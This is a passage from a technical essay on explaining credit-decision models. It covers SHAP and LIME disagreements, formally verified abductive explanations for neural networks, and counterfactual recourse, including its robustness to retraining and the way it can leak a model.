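They set ε to 0.0015 and α to 0.015. Halving the error takes about four times as many orders. To keep their tool fast, they use only a sample of inputs to check whether features "guarantee" an output. The bound limits the error from sampling orders, but it doesn't cover counterexamples missing from the input sample.

### When attribution methods disagree

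Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their tool's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and puts most weight on the top few features. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on American census data and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP misleads in almost all the tests, but they use their own scores as the standard. The two tools estimate the values of different games, so their rankings could differ even if both were exact.

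The loan refusal shows how much of the disagreement comes from the question being asked. To make LIME comparable, the table converts the coefficients from LIME's widest kernel into contributions relative to the average applicant.

| Method | Income | Record | Guarantor | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, all applicants equally common | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.38 |
| SHAP, compared with approved applicants | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
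| LIME, widest kernel | +0.38 | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Corrected scores (no direction) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

LIME ranks income first, while the other methods rank it last. LIME's pushes also add up to a rise, although the output fell by 0.38. Efficiency rules out a wrong total. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the altered copies are weighted in a certain way, so the axioms can replace the arbitrary choice of kernel width. The comparison group must still be chosen, and that choice accounts for the difference between the first two rows.

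Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose agreement as a test of whether to trust an explanation. They set out two criteria:

- Explanation method robustness: one method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones.
- Explanatory robustness: different methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, and shouldn't also agree across cases that are clearly different.

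In symbols, let X(z) be a method's explanation of a case z, which consists of an input and its output. Let d be a distance between explanations and d′ a distance between cases. The first criterion is

d′(z₁, z₂) < ε implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

The second line matters because a method that gave every case the same explanation would pass the first. Schuster and Boge cite a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. Many of the maps looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random weights. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second line because the same explanation is sometimes right for different cases.

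To compare two methods, we first apply a conversion c to the second method's explanation X̂(z) to make it comparable with X(z), as in the table for LIME. Agreement then requires d(X(z), c(X̂(z))) < ε. Schuster and Boge report that in some studies SHAP and LIME rarely agree.

The criteria leave the tolerances to the context, so a supervisor would still have to choose the numbers. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can all be wrong, and treat robustness as necessary for trust but not sufficient. They want robustness mainly because there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. That is less of a problem for Shapley values, because once a lender has fixed the game, +5/24 is the only correct score for steady income. But the lender may still have fixed the wrong game, and two methods that share a bad choice of comparison group will agree with each other.

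### From scores to reasons for refusal

A lender can turn attributions into reasons mechanically. It computes the scores, discards the positive ones, ranks the rest by size and prints a standard phrase for each of the top few. For the applicant with steady income, this produces "no clean credit record" and "no guarantor". Both are relevant to the refusal, and the disputed score for income is discarded because it is positive. The kind of example critics favour is therefore a weaker objection here than it seems, provided that the lender considers sign as well as size.

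The method fails for the applicant who has a clean record but neither steady income nor a guarantor. The model refuses her only because she lacks steady income. Her SHAP scores are −10/24 for income, +2/24 for her record and −1/24 for the missing guarantor. The notice would correctly begin with income but could add "no guarantor", the same misleading reason that the calculations in the commentary on Regulation B produced. Comparing her with approved applicants doesn't remove this reason, since the missing guarantor then scores −1/9. The lender could ignore small scores, but no axiom sets the threshold.

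The axioms give more support to a ranking, such as the ordered list of key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender can defensibly base that list on Shapley values if it also states the comparison group, how it filled in absent features and the error of its estimate. An auditor could then recompute the scores and check that they add up. The axioms don't support telling an applicant that each listed factor was enough to cause the refusal, or that fixing it would help.

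Shapley values also don't allow the lender to publish a fixed deduction for a missing guarantor that applies to every applicant. Sheh, in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for American insurance regulators, stresses that a SHAP estimate is valid only for the specific case. Under the same model and the same population, the missing guarantor scores −7/24 for the applicant with steady income and −1/24 for the applicant without it.

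## Can an explanation be proved correct?

Logic-based methods test whether certain facts were enough to force a refusal. A computer either proves that they were or finds an exception. Shapley values don't show which facts were enough.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let f be the model and v the applicant's values. A set S of features is an abductive explanation of the decision f(v) if

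for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

and taking any feature out of S would break the guarantee. A set T of features is a contrastive explanation if

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside T, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

and no smaller part of T would do. An abductive explanation lists facts that force the decision. A contrastive explanation lists facts that could reverse it if they were free to change, without giving the new values they would need.

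Here are all the explanations for four of the eight possible loan applicants:

| Applicant has | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady income only | Refuse | {record, guarantor} | {record}, {guarantor} |
| Clean record only | Refuse | {income} | {income} |
| None of the three | Refuse | {income}, {record, guarantor} | {income, record}, {income, guarantor} |
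| All three | Approve | {income, record}, {income, guarantor} | {income}, {record, guarantor} |

In every row, each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive one. This is part of a general duality that, according to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, researchers proved by building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosis. The explanations of each kind are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every explanation of the other kind.

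A set of features S guarantees a decision exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation T, then changing the features in T can flip the decision while S stays fixed, so S does not guarantee the decision. Conversely, if S does not guarantee the decision, then changing features outside S can flip it, so those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. Programs that list all the explanations of a decision use this duality, because each explanation they find narrows the search for the others.

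### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value, which trivially guarantees the decision. Then, in a single pass, it frees each feature in turn, uses a solver to check whether the decision can now change, and fixes the feature again if so. A solver is a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist.

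For the applicant with steady income only, the run goes like this:

1. Free income. The solver looks for someone with no clean record and no guarantor whom the model approves. Nobody fits, so income stays free.
2. Free the record too. The solver finds an applicant with steady income and a clean record, whom the model approves. The record goes back.
3. Free the guarantor, with income still free. The solver finds an applicant with steady income and a guarantor, whom the model approves. The guarantor goes back.

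This leaves {record, guarantor}, the only abductive explanation of her refusal. The explanation "You have neither a clean record nor a guarantor" has now been proved correct. The two people the solver found each differ from her in one feature, so the record alone and the guarantor alone are also contrastive explanations.

One pass is enough, because freeing more features never makes a decision harder to change. If step 2 has to restore the record, for example, no later step could free it. The number of solver calls therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the algorithm to early-1990s work on contradictory constraints, and mention a claim that it is already implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843).

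The order in which the algorithm frees the features can affect the answer. For the applicant who has none of the three, it ends with {record, guarantor} if it frees income first, and with {income} if it frees the record first. Both sets are minimal, since neither contains an unnecessary feature, but only {income} is the smallest possible.

### How hard is the search?

The amount of computation needed depends mostly on how hard the solver's problem is, which varies with the type of model. In the table, "polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes a calculation practical.

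| Model | Finding one minimal explanation | Further results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision trees | Polynomial time | Finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard |
| Naive Bayes classifiers | Polynomial time | Each further abductive explanation also takes polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifiers | Polynomial time, if running the model does | The algorithm needs only the model's outputs |
| Decision lists, random forests, boosted trees | Hard in theory | Solvers often handle even large models |
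| Neural networks | Hard in theory and in practice | Even one solver question is NP-hard |

NP-hard problems have no known method that is fast in every case. But Marques-Silva points out that NP-hardness describes the worst case, and that solvers for logical formulas have improved enormously over two decades. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, exact explanations can be faster to compute than those of Anchors, a popular sampling method that guarantees neither sufficiency nor minimality.

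### An explainer with its own proof

A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature never lowers the output. The loan model is monotonic, since a steady income, a clean record or a guarantor never counts against an applicant. Lenders have good reason to want this, because refusing somebody for having a clean record would be hard to defend.

Monotonicity makes the solver unnecessary. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2022 tutorial, describes the method in detail. It sets all the free features to their lowest values, then to their highest, and runs the model on both inputs. If the two outputs agree, every combination in between must give the same output. When our applicant's income is free, the two extremes are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and both outputs are refusals. When the record is also free, the extremes are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the outputs differ, so the record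 must be fixed again. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) introduced algorithms of this kind. They treat the model as a black box, so an auditor could run them without seeing the lender's code, provided the model is monotonic.

An algorithm can be correct on paper while the program that implements it has a bug. Hurault and Marques-Silva address this problem for monotonic classifiers in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, noting that verification tools are complex and therefore error-prone. They proved the explanation algorithms correct in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then extracted working code from the proofs. They also showed that the algorithms work for a larger family, called stable classifiers. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) deals with listing explanations of monotonic classifiers.

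This is about as certain as an explanation can be, but it covers a narrow class of models. For most others, users still have to trust the solver and the translation of the model into logic.

### Neural networks and the region around an input

Most of the difficulty with neural networks comes from their nonlinear units. The commonest is the ReLU, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. One ReLU is enough for the loan model:

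t = max(2 × income + record + guarantor − 2.5, 0), and approve if t > 0

A solver has to consider two cases for this unit, depending on whether the sum is positive. With 100 units there can be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, although good solvers rule out most of them without checking them individually.

Researchers had already built tools for a closely related question, whether small changes to an input can make a network change its answer. Such changes are known as adversarial examples. The deletion algorithm can use these tools if its question becomes a robustness query. Let B be the set of freed features. The query is whether

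f(x′) = f(v) for every x′ that equals v outside B and differs from v by at most ε on each feature in B

This is the stability property in ISO/IEC 24029-2, except that some features stay fixed.

The limit ε makes verification easier and keeps the explanation meaningful. If freed pixels could take any value, someone could paint a different digit over most of a picture, so the explanation would have to include almost every pixel. But ε can also be too small. If ε is 0.1 in the one-unit network, the refused applicant's sum is at most 2.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −0.1, so no allowed change can reverse the decision and the explanation is empty.

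The limit is a serious problem for applicants because it again allows opposite decisions for the same stated reasons, as with Clive and Bessie. If the limit on age is two years, an explanation that leaves out age does not cover an applicant who is ten years older. She could match every stated reason and still get the loan. A lender that uses such an explanation should state the region along with the reasons.

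### From VeriX to larger networks

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) ran the deletion algorithm with a neural-network verifier as the solver. They tested it on image recognition and on a network for taxiing aircraft. For a handwritten "2", the explanation included many of the white pixels that form the digit, but also some black background pixels, because changing those could make the network classify the image as a "0" or a "3". For every pixel in the explanation, the verifier supplied an altered image that the network classified differently.

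VeriX processes the least sensitive pixels first, which tends to produce smaller explanations. Its successor, VeriX+ (*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, 2024), made the explanations smaller and faster to compute, partly by testing pixels in groups. Both depended on exact verifiers and worked only on tiny networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) puts the practical limit for truly minimal explanations at networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

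Abstract interpretation raises that limit by giving up some precision. It calculates bounds that are certain to contain every possible output in a region, rather than working out those outputs exactly. If the bounds rule out every other class, the proof is as good as an exact one. If they don't, either another class is possible or the bounds are too loose. The method can't distinguish these cases, so it has to keep the feature. The resulting explanation still guarantees the output, but it may contain features that an exact verifier would have removed.

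*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to free many features at once. Testing features separately isn't enough for this. For the applicant with none of the three, each feature can change alone without reversing the refusal, but changing income and record together can reverse it. FAME therefore sets a budget for how much the freed features can add to the sum. In the one-unit network her sum is −2.5, so they can add at most 2.5 in total. Income could add 2, the record 1 and the guarantor 1. The record and the guarantor fit within the budget together, which leaves {income} as the explanation. In a larger network the amounts are upper bounds, and there is a budget for every rival class. After freeing a batch, FAME recalculates the bounds and tries to free more.

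Boumazouza and colleagues compared VeriX+ alone with a combination that uses FAME for most of the explanation and VeriX+ to finish it. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Network | VeriX+ alone: features kept | Time | FAME, then VeriX+: features kept | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
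| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

FAME's explanations were larger on the third network, although the FAME paper describes them as consistently smaller. The gain in speed also varies a lot. Without the final exact step, FAME took between 5 and 9 seconds on all four networks, and its explanations were almost as small.

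Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a ResNet, a network with shortcuts between layers, on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated batches freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, while a single batch freed only five or six. They report a lower average for the full procedure, 241 freed pixels, although its extra stage should only increase the number. The two averages may cover different images. On either figure, more than half the pixels remain in the explanation.

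Most verifiers stop after a time limit, which can leave it undecided whether a feature matters. Earlier methods put undecided features in the explanation as if they mattered. De Palma and colleagues instead put them in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later tests. This widens the search, so the verifier finds more inputs that change the output. The final explanation distinguishes features with a demonstrated effect from those left undecided.

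These are the results on handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels:

| ReLUs in the network | Images tested | Pixels in the explanation | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The sizes in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the two small networks got ordinary explanations and the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.1 to 0.25 down the table. In the last row, 249 of the 457 pixels were unknown. The older definition took about four hours per image on that network and found no input that changed the output. Three images are very few, and De Palma and colleagues call these networks small compared with many in real use, while language models are far larger still.

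### Additive models and credit data

Lenders don't usually need to classify photographs, and for tables of applicant data there is a more promising design. A neural additive model has the form

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β is a constant and each fᵢ is a small neural network that reads only one feature. For a yes-or-no decision, the model compares the total with zero. The loan model fits this form, with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 and a constant of −2.5.

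The additive structure removes most of FAME's difficulty because features can't interact before the final sum. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) first use a verifier to find how far each feature could push the total towards the opposite decision. They sort the features by this amount and fix the most influential ones until the rest can't reverse the decision. This gives the smallest explanation within the chosen region. Finding it for an ordinary network could require checking every possible set of features.

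On FICO HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit lines, the new method's explanations averaged 5.6 features. The deletion algorithm's averaged 15.6 when it took the features in their listed order and 9.5 when it started with the least sensitive. However, the new method was slower, taking 318 seconds, compared with 146 for deletion in listed order and 250 for deletion by sensitivity. On another dataset, CREDIT, the new method's explanations averaged 3.8 features and took 133 seconds. Deletion by sensitivity produced explanations almost as small but took 408 seconds.

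Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each proof with a test on 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, but a verifier confirmed only 31% of these explanations on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC. This is good evidence for using proofs in lending, because even 1,000 samples of a single feature can miss a narrow peak that reverses a decision.

### When a proved explanation is too long

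In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva calls rigour paramount in high-stakes uses, but a refused applicant also needs an explanation she can read. She can't do much with 457 pixels, and even 5.6 features is more than the four reasons described as helpful in the American commentary on Regulation B.

One reply is to accept a guarantee that holds with high probability. A set S then qualifies if

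P( f(x) = f(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ p

for some chosen p, such as 0.95. Suppose the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common. The model refuses three quarters of those without a clean record, so at p = 0.75 the record alone explains our applicant's refusal. That is shorter, but a quarter of the people it describes get the loan, and it no longer tells her that a guarantor would help. It also depends on the population. If 90% of applicants had steady income, the model would refuse only 55% of those without a clean record.

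Probabilistic explanations can be harder to compute than exact ones. Finding the smallest probabilistic explanation is impractical for most models, though a relaxed version takes polynomial time for decision trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede that the relaxed version gives only weak guarantees of quality.

An explanation can also be too specific. If it fixes an applicant's income at exactly €21,340, hardly anyone else matches it, so the promise of equal treatment applies to almost no one else. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations, which replace each exact value with a range that still guarantees the decision, such as any income below €24,000. These are no harder to compute in theory, and other applicants can compare their own details with the ranges.

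Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that a verifier should concentrate on the most dangerous mistakes, because confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign. Their method finds the pixels most likely to cause the dangerous mistake and proves that changing them by up to ε won't cause it. This is an "even if" explanation, which lists what may change instead of what must stay fixed. The proof covers only one alternative, so the system could still mistake the stop sign for some other sign. A lender that can approve, refuse or refer an application to a manager could similarly check only whether a refusal might have become an approval.

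### Applicants who can't exist

The definition of an abductive explanation covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that in practice nobody will act as guarantor for someone without a clean record. The solver was not given this fact, so in step 3 of the deletion run it restored the guarantor feature because of a hypothetical person with steady income, a guarantor and no clean record. If that combination were excluded, the lack of a clean record would be enough to guarantee the refusal, and the explanation would be half as long.

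Researchers have responded by inferring constraints on the inputs and making the solver apply them. This gives shorter explanations, but the guarantee depends on the constraints being true. Suppose one constraint is that no applicant with a bad record has a guarantor. The first applicant who has both could get a loan that the "proved" explanation ruled out. This risk is negligible for a constraint that is true by definition, such as that nobody has worked for longer than they have lived, but greater for a pattern that merely held in last year's data.

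### Proof and fairness

A proof doesn't show that a rule is fair, as the lender that refuses people by postcode illustrated. Such a lender may also have several sound explanations to choose from. Suppose it also refuses anyone without a steady income, and an applicant from one of those postcodes has none. "You have no steady income" and "you live in this postcode" would both be proved, minimal explanations of her refusal. The lender could truthfully give her the first and leave out the postcode.

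An auditor can counter this by asking for all the explanations, or by asking whether a particular feature appears in any of them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest asking whether gender appears in any explanation of a bank's decision to refuse a loan. A computer can answer this kind of question in polynomial time for decision trees, but for some other kinds of logical rule it is harder than finding a single explanation. A "yes" would deserve investigation, but a "no" wouldn't clear the lender, because the model could still disadvantage women through a feature closely correlated with gender, such as part-time work.

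## What would have changed the decision?

An applicant who has a proof that certain facts forced the refusal must still work out what to do about it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving her a counterfactual explanation, which states specific changes to the input that would have produced a different output. Unlike a contrastive explanation, it gives the new values. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and adds that it would have approved the loan with an income of £45,000.

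Wachter and Mittelstadt had already argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. With Russell, they said organisations should give counterfactuals anyway, for favourable decisions as well as refusals. The counterfactuals were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better result next time. The three thought a lender could do all this without revealing the model's internal logic, which even in their small test network consisted of 941 weights.

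### The closest input with a different output

Let x be the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the desired output. The method searches for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and d measures how far x′ is from the applicant. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the distance. In practice the program picks a λ, finds the best x′, and raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The optimisers that train neural networks also work here, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

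For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values of feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper for a feature that varies a lot. Using absolute differences instead of squares tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes for a shorter letter.

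If the eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, every MAD is 1/2 and each changed feature costs 2. The applicant with steady income only has these options (giving up her income would just add to the cost):

| Change | Model's decision | Value of the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Refuse | λ |
| Clean record | Approve | 2 |
| Guarantor | Approve | 2 |
| Both | Approve | 4 |

While λ is below 2, the cheapest option is to change nothing. Above 2, the record and the guarantor tie.

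The tie depends on the population, so an applicant would get different advice because of other people's data. The formula divides by each feature's MAD, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature unless exactly half the population has it. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation when the MAD is zero. If 90% of applicants have a clean record and 20% have a guarantor, changing the record adds 3.3 to the distance and adding a guarantor adds 2.5, so adding a guarantor is the smaller change. If only 60% have a clean record, changing the record adds 2.0 and becomes the smaller change.

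Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance matters with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. These are the answers for two students whose predictions were below average:

| Distance | White student (grades 2.7, test 18.3) | Black student (grades 3.3, test 28.0) |
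| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared differences | Grades 8.4, test 20.6 | Grades 5.3, test 28.9, race white |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | Grades 2.9, test 34.1 | Grades 3.4, test 33.4, race white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | Test 34.9 | Test 33.5, race white |

The change in the first row would require impossible grades, because grades span a much smaller range than test scores and so even a large change in them counts as small. The search had also produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, until the researchers restricted race to the two codes in the data.

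Anyone who can run the model can check that a counterfactual works by running it once. Showing that it is the closest one is much harder. The search can get stuck at a counterfactual that is close but not the closest, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. A verifier can prove that no counterfactual exists within a given distance, but De Palma and colleagues report that even finding one counterfactual with a verifier can become infeasible on networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units.

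### Advice the applicant can follow

A real default stays on the applicant's record for years whatever she does, but she may be able to find a guarantor. Both counterfactuals are true, but only the second is recourse, meaning advice that a person can act on. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) calls a counterfactual feasible if it keeps unchangeable features fixed, moves certain others only in the allowed direction, and respects known causal relationships. It defines recourse as a feasible counterfactual that is also close to the original and changes few features.

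The lender can't always know what is feasible, since the applicant may have nobody to ask. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) treats such limits as specific to each person and includes a simple way to ask people about them.

Now suppose the default on her record is somebody else's. "With a clean record, we would have approved you" was useless as recourse, but now it is the counterfactual she needs, because it gives her a reason to check her credit file. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find a similar split in discrimination cases, where the features that matter for contesting a decision, such as race or age, are mostly ones people can't change. A single counterfactual therefore can't be expected to serve both recourse and contestation. Huang and Grote also consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors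 in data, which seems right for models with many features. With three features she would spot the false entry quickly, but with three hundred the lender's chosen counterfactual might not mention it.

### How many variations, how large, and who chooses?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice accepted that counterfactuals may be enough but didn't require them. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, presents them as part of what the company must explain, which is stronger than the judgment's wording. The Court also placed the right to check one's data for errors elsewhere in Article 15(1), in the general right of access, so a counterfactual doesn't have to be the only way to find those errors.

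The judgment doesn't set a number of variations, and one may be too few. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change. He would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he should be able to use the second fact to contest the decision even though it isn't the closest counterfactual. An employer that reports only the first can hide the second, much as the lender could hide its postcode rule. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. In their data, the white students' final counterfactuals never changed race, though the network clearly used it.

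Listing every suspicious variation soon becomes impractical. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Only a test that changes both would reveal this, and ten such yes-or-no features can be changed in 1,023 different combinations.

Huang and Grote would instead let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The organisation, whose interests may conflict with those people's, would then lose some of its control over which counterfactuals are tested. This would help Kenji, who has a suspicion to test, more than someone who doesn't know what to test.

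The size of the variation matters because people take time to act. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt and that being 34 won't matter. If the bank's model is complicated, both assumptions may be wrong.

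They call a counterfactual x′ stable if every input in some box around it gets the favourable decision, where a box sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They also define stability around the original input, where the same change works for similar applicants. They prove that a counterfactual is informative about the model, in a precise sense, if and only if it has at least one of these kinds of stability. But the box can be tiny, so they want lenders to state its size on an "explanation card". In their example, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this works for any larger sum too, provided she doesn't open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants could change the result. A card for the loan model would add "as long as you keep your steady income", because a guarantor doesn't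 help an applicant without steady income.

### When the lender retrains its model

The model may also change while she is saving. The closest counterfactual tends to lie just on the approval side of the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can turn the approval into a rejection. A robust counterfactual remains valid under a specified range of model changes.

The one-unit network from the previous section approves when 2 × income + record + guarantor − 2.5 is positive. With a guarantor, the applicant's sum is 0.5. If each weight and the constant may move by up to δ, the sum is at least 0.5 − 3δ, so approval is certain for any δ below 1/6. If she also has a clean record, the sum is at least 1.5 − 4δ, so approval is certain under larger shifts, for any δ below 3/8.

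Kostrzewa and Zięba tested counterfactuals against eight kinds of model change, with 25 changed networks of each kind for every original network. The changes included new random starting weights, resampled training data and different architectures. These are some of the results on HELOC, the home-equity credit data, with distance given as the average change per feature in MAD units:

| Method | Protection against model change | Counterfactuals that still worked | Distance |
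| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues' | None | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the weights | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests an ensemble of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | Proves validity for all small changes to the weights | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX | Moves towards a stable approved case in the training data | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, stricter setting | The same, with a higher stability threshold | 100.0% | 1.37 |

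Nearly half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed after the model changed, although no kind of change altered more than about 5% of predictions on average. The update would hardly show up in an accuracy report, but many people who had followed the advice would be refused again.

On this dataset, APΔS's counterfactuals are both closer and far more robust than the ordinary method's. But on breast-cancer data, they survived 94% of small weight changes and only 11% of retrainings from new starting weights. The APΔS certificate covers only small weight changes. RNCE's proofs have the same limit, and Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute its good results under retraining to the particular procedures they used. In the one-unit network, retraining might move the constant from −2.5 to −3.2, a change neither guarantee covers. The guarantor alone would then no longer be enough to change the decision, but the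 guarantor and a clean record together would.

Another method tested, ROAR, relies on a LIME approximation for neural networks. Even on the original model, 7% of its counterfactuals for HELOC and 27% for wine-quality data didn't work.

Other researchers state the guarantee as a probability. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) requires high confidence in the new output and low variance across plausible models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set the minimum average probability of approval across an ensemble. In both cases a lender still has to decide which future models are plausible, and it knows its retraining plans better than the applicant does.

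### When the advice changes the data

Wachter and colleagues treated features as independent, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. This assumption can produce advice nobody can follow. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the example of telling someone to get more education while keeping the same income, even though one affects the other.

Advice that people can follow may still fail if many of them follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours programmers with a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A degree teaches skills, whereas activity on GitHub is usually a result of skill, and people can fake it with software. If rejected applicants do so, the activity stops predicting ability, and the retrained model stops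 using it. Lenders could have the same problem with guarantors if applicants start naming people who have no money.

König and colleagues compare three methods, which all minimise the person's cost but impose different conditions:

- Counterfactual explanation: the model accepts the changed input.
- Causal recourse: after the person acts, and the effects spread to her other features, the model accepts her with at least a chosen probability.
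- Improvement-focused recourse: after she acts, she is actually qualified with at least that probability.

For a loan, "qualified" would mean that she would repay. In a simulation based on real college-admissions data, König and colleagues retrained the model after applicants had followed each method's advice. Acceptance of these applicants fell by nearly 80% under the first two methods and stayed the same under the third. König and colleagues had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvement, so the size of the fall doesn't predict what would happen in lending.

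Even improvement-focused advice can fail. König and colleagues construct an example in which a model rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who also tend to lack an ability the data doesn't record, working independently. The employer advises them to get degrees. Once they make up 20% of the new training data, a degree is weaker evidence than before, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree and an active GitHub account. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the advice concerns only causes of being qualified and certain assumptions about how causes combine hold.

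Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the model and the advice together. Their lender repeatedly predicts how people will respond, including the effect on their real ability to repay, and retrains on the result. For linear scores, they prove that this settles close to a model that retraining would leave unchanged, given enough data and provided that

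κ < γ / (βΛ)

Here κ measures how strongly people respond to advice, γ and β describe the shape of the training loss, and Λ is larger when features are easy to change or when changing one affects others. If people respond too strongly, the proof no longer applies. On credit data, the resulting models gave people less reason to game them, for instance by opening dummy credit cards. The method requires knowing which features affect which others, and by how much. Lenders rarely know this, and an error would undermine the guarantee.

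### How counterfactuals leak the model

Counterfactuals can together reveal an entire model, although Wachter and colleagues expected them to protect trade secrets better than other explanations because each reveals only a few dependencies. Suppose an applicant with no steady income, no clean record and no guarantor asks for every minimal change that would get her the loan. The lender answers "steady income and a clean record, or steady income and a guarantor". If she also knows that none of the three ever counts against anyone, she can work out the entire model.

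Counterfactual explanations can also reveal larger models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that uses optimal counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees and tree ensembles exactly. The attack works because these counterfactuals lie on the decision boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) warns that explanations can also expose sensitive information about the underlying data.

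*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that applicants could use a reconstructed model to estimate their chances without making a formal application, which can itself affect a credit score. Lenders will like reconstruction less, and Huang and Grote's proposal would add to their worries. A limit on queries per person does little to stop a competitor from reconstructing the model if it recruits enough applicants.

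## Can a complex model be explained both simply and accurately?

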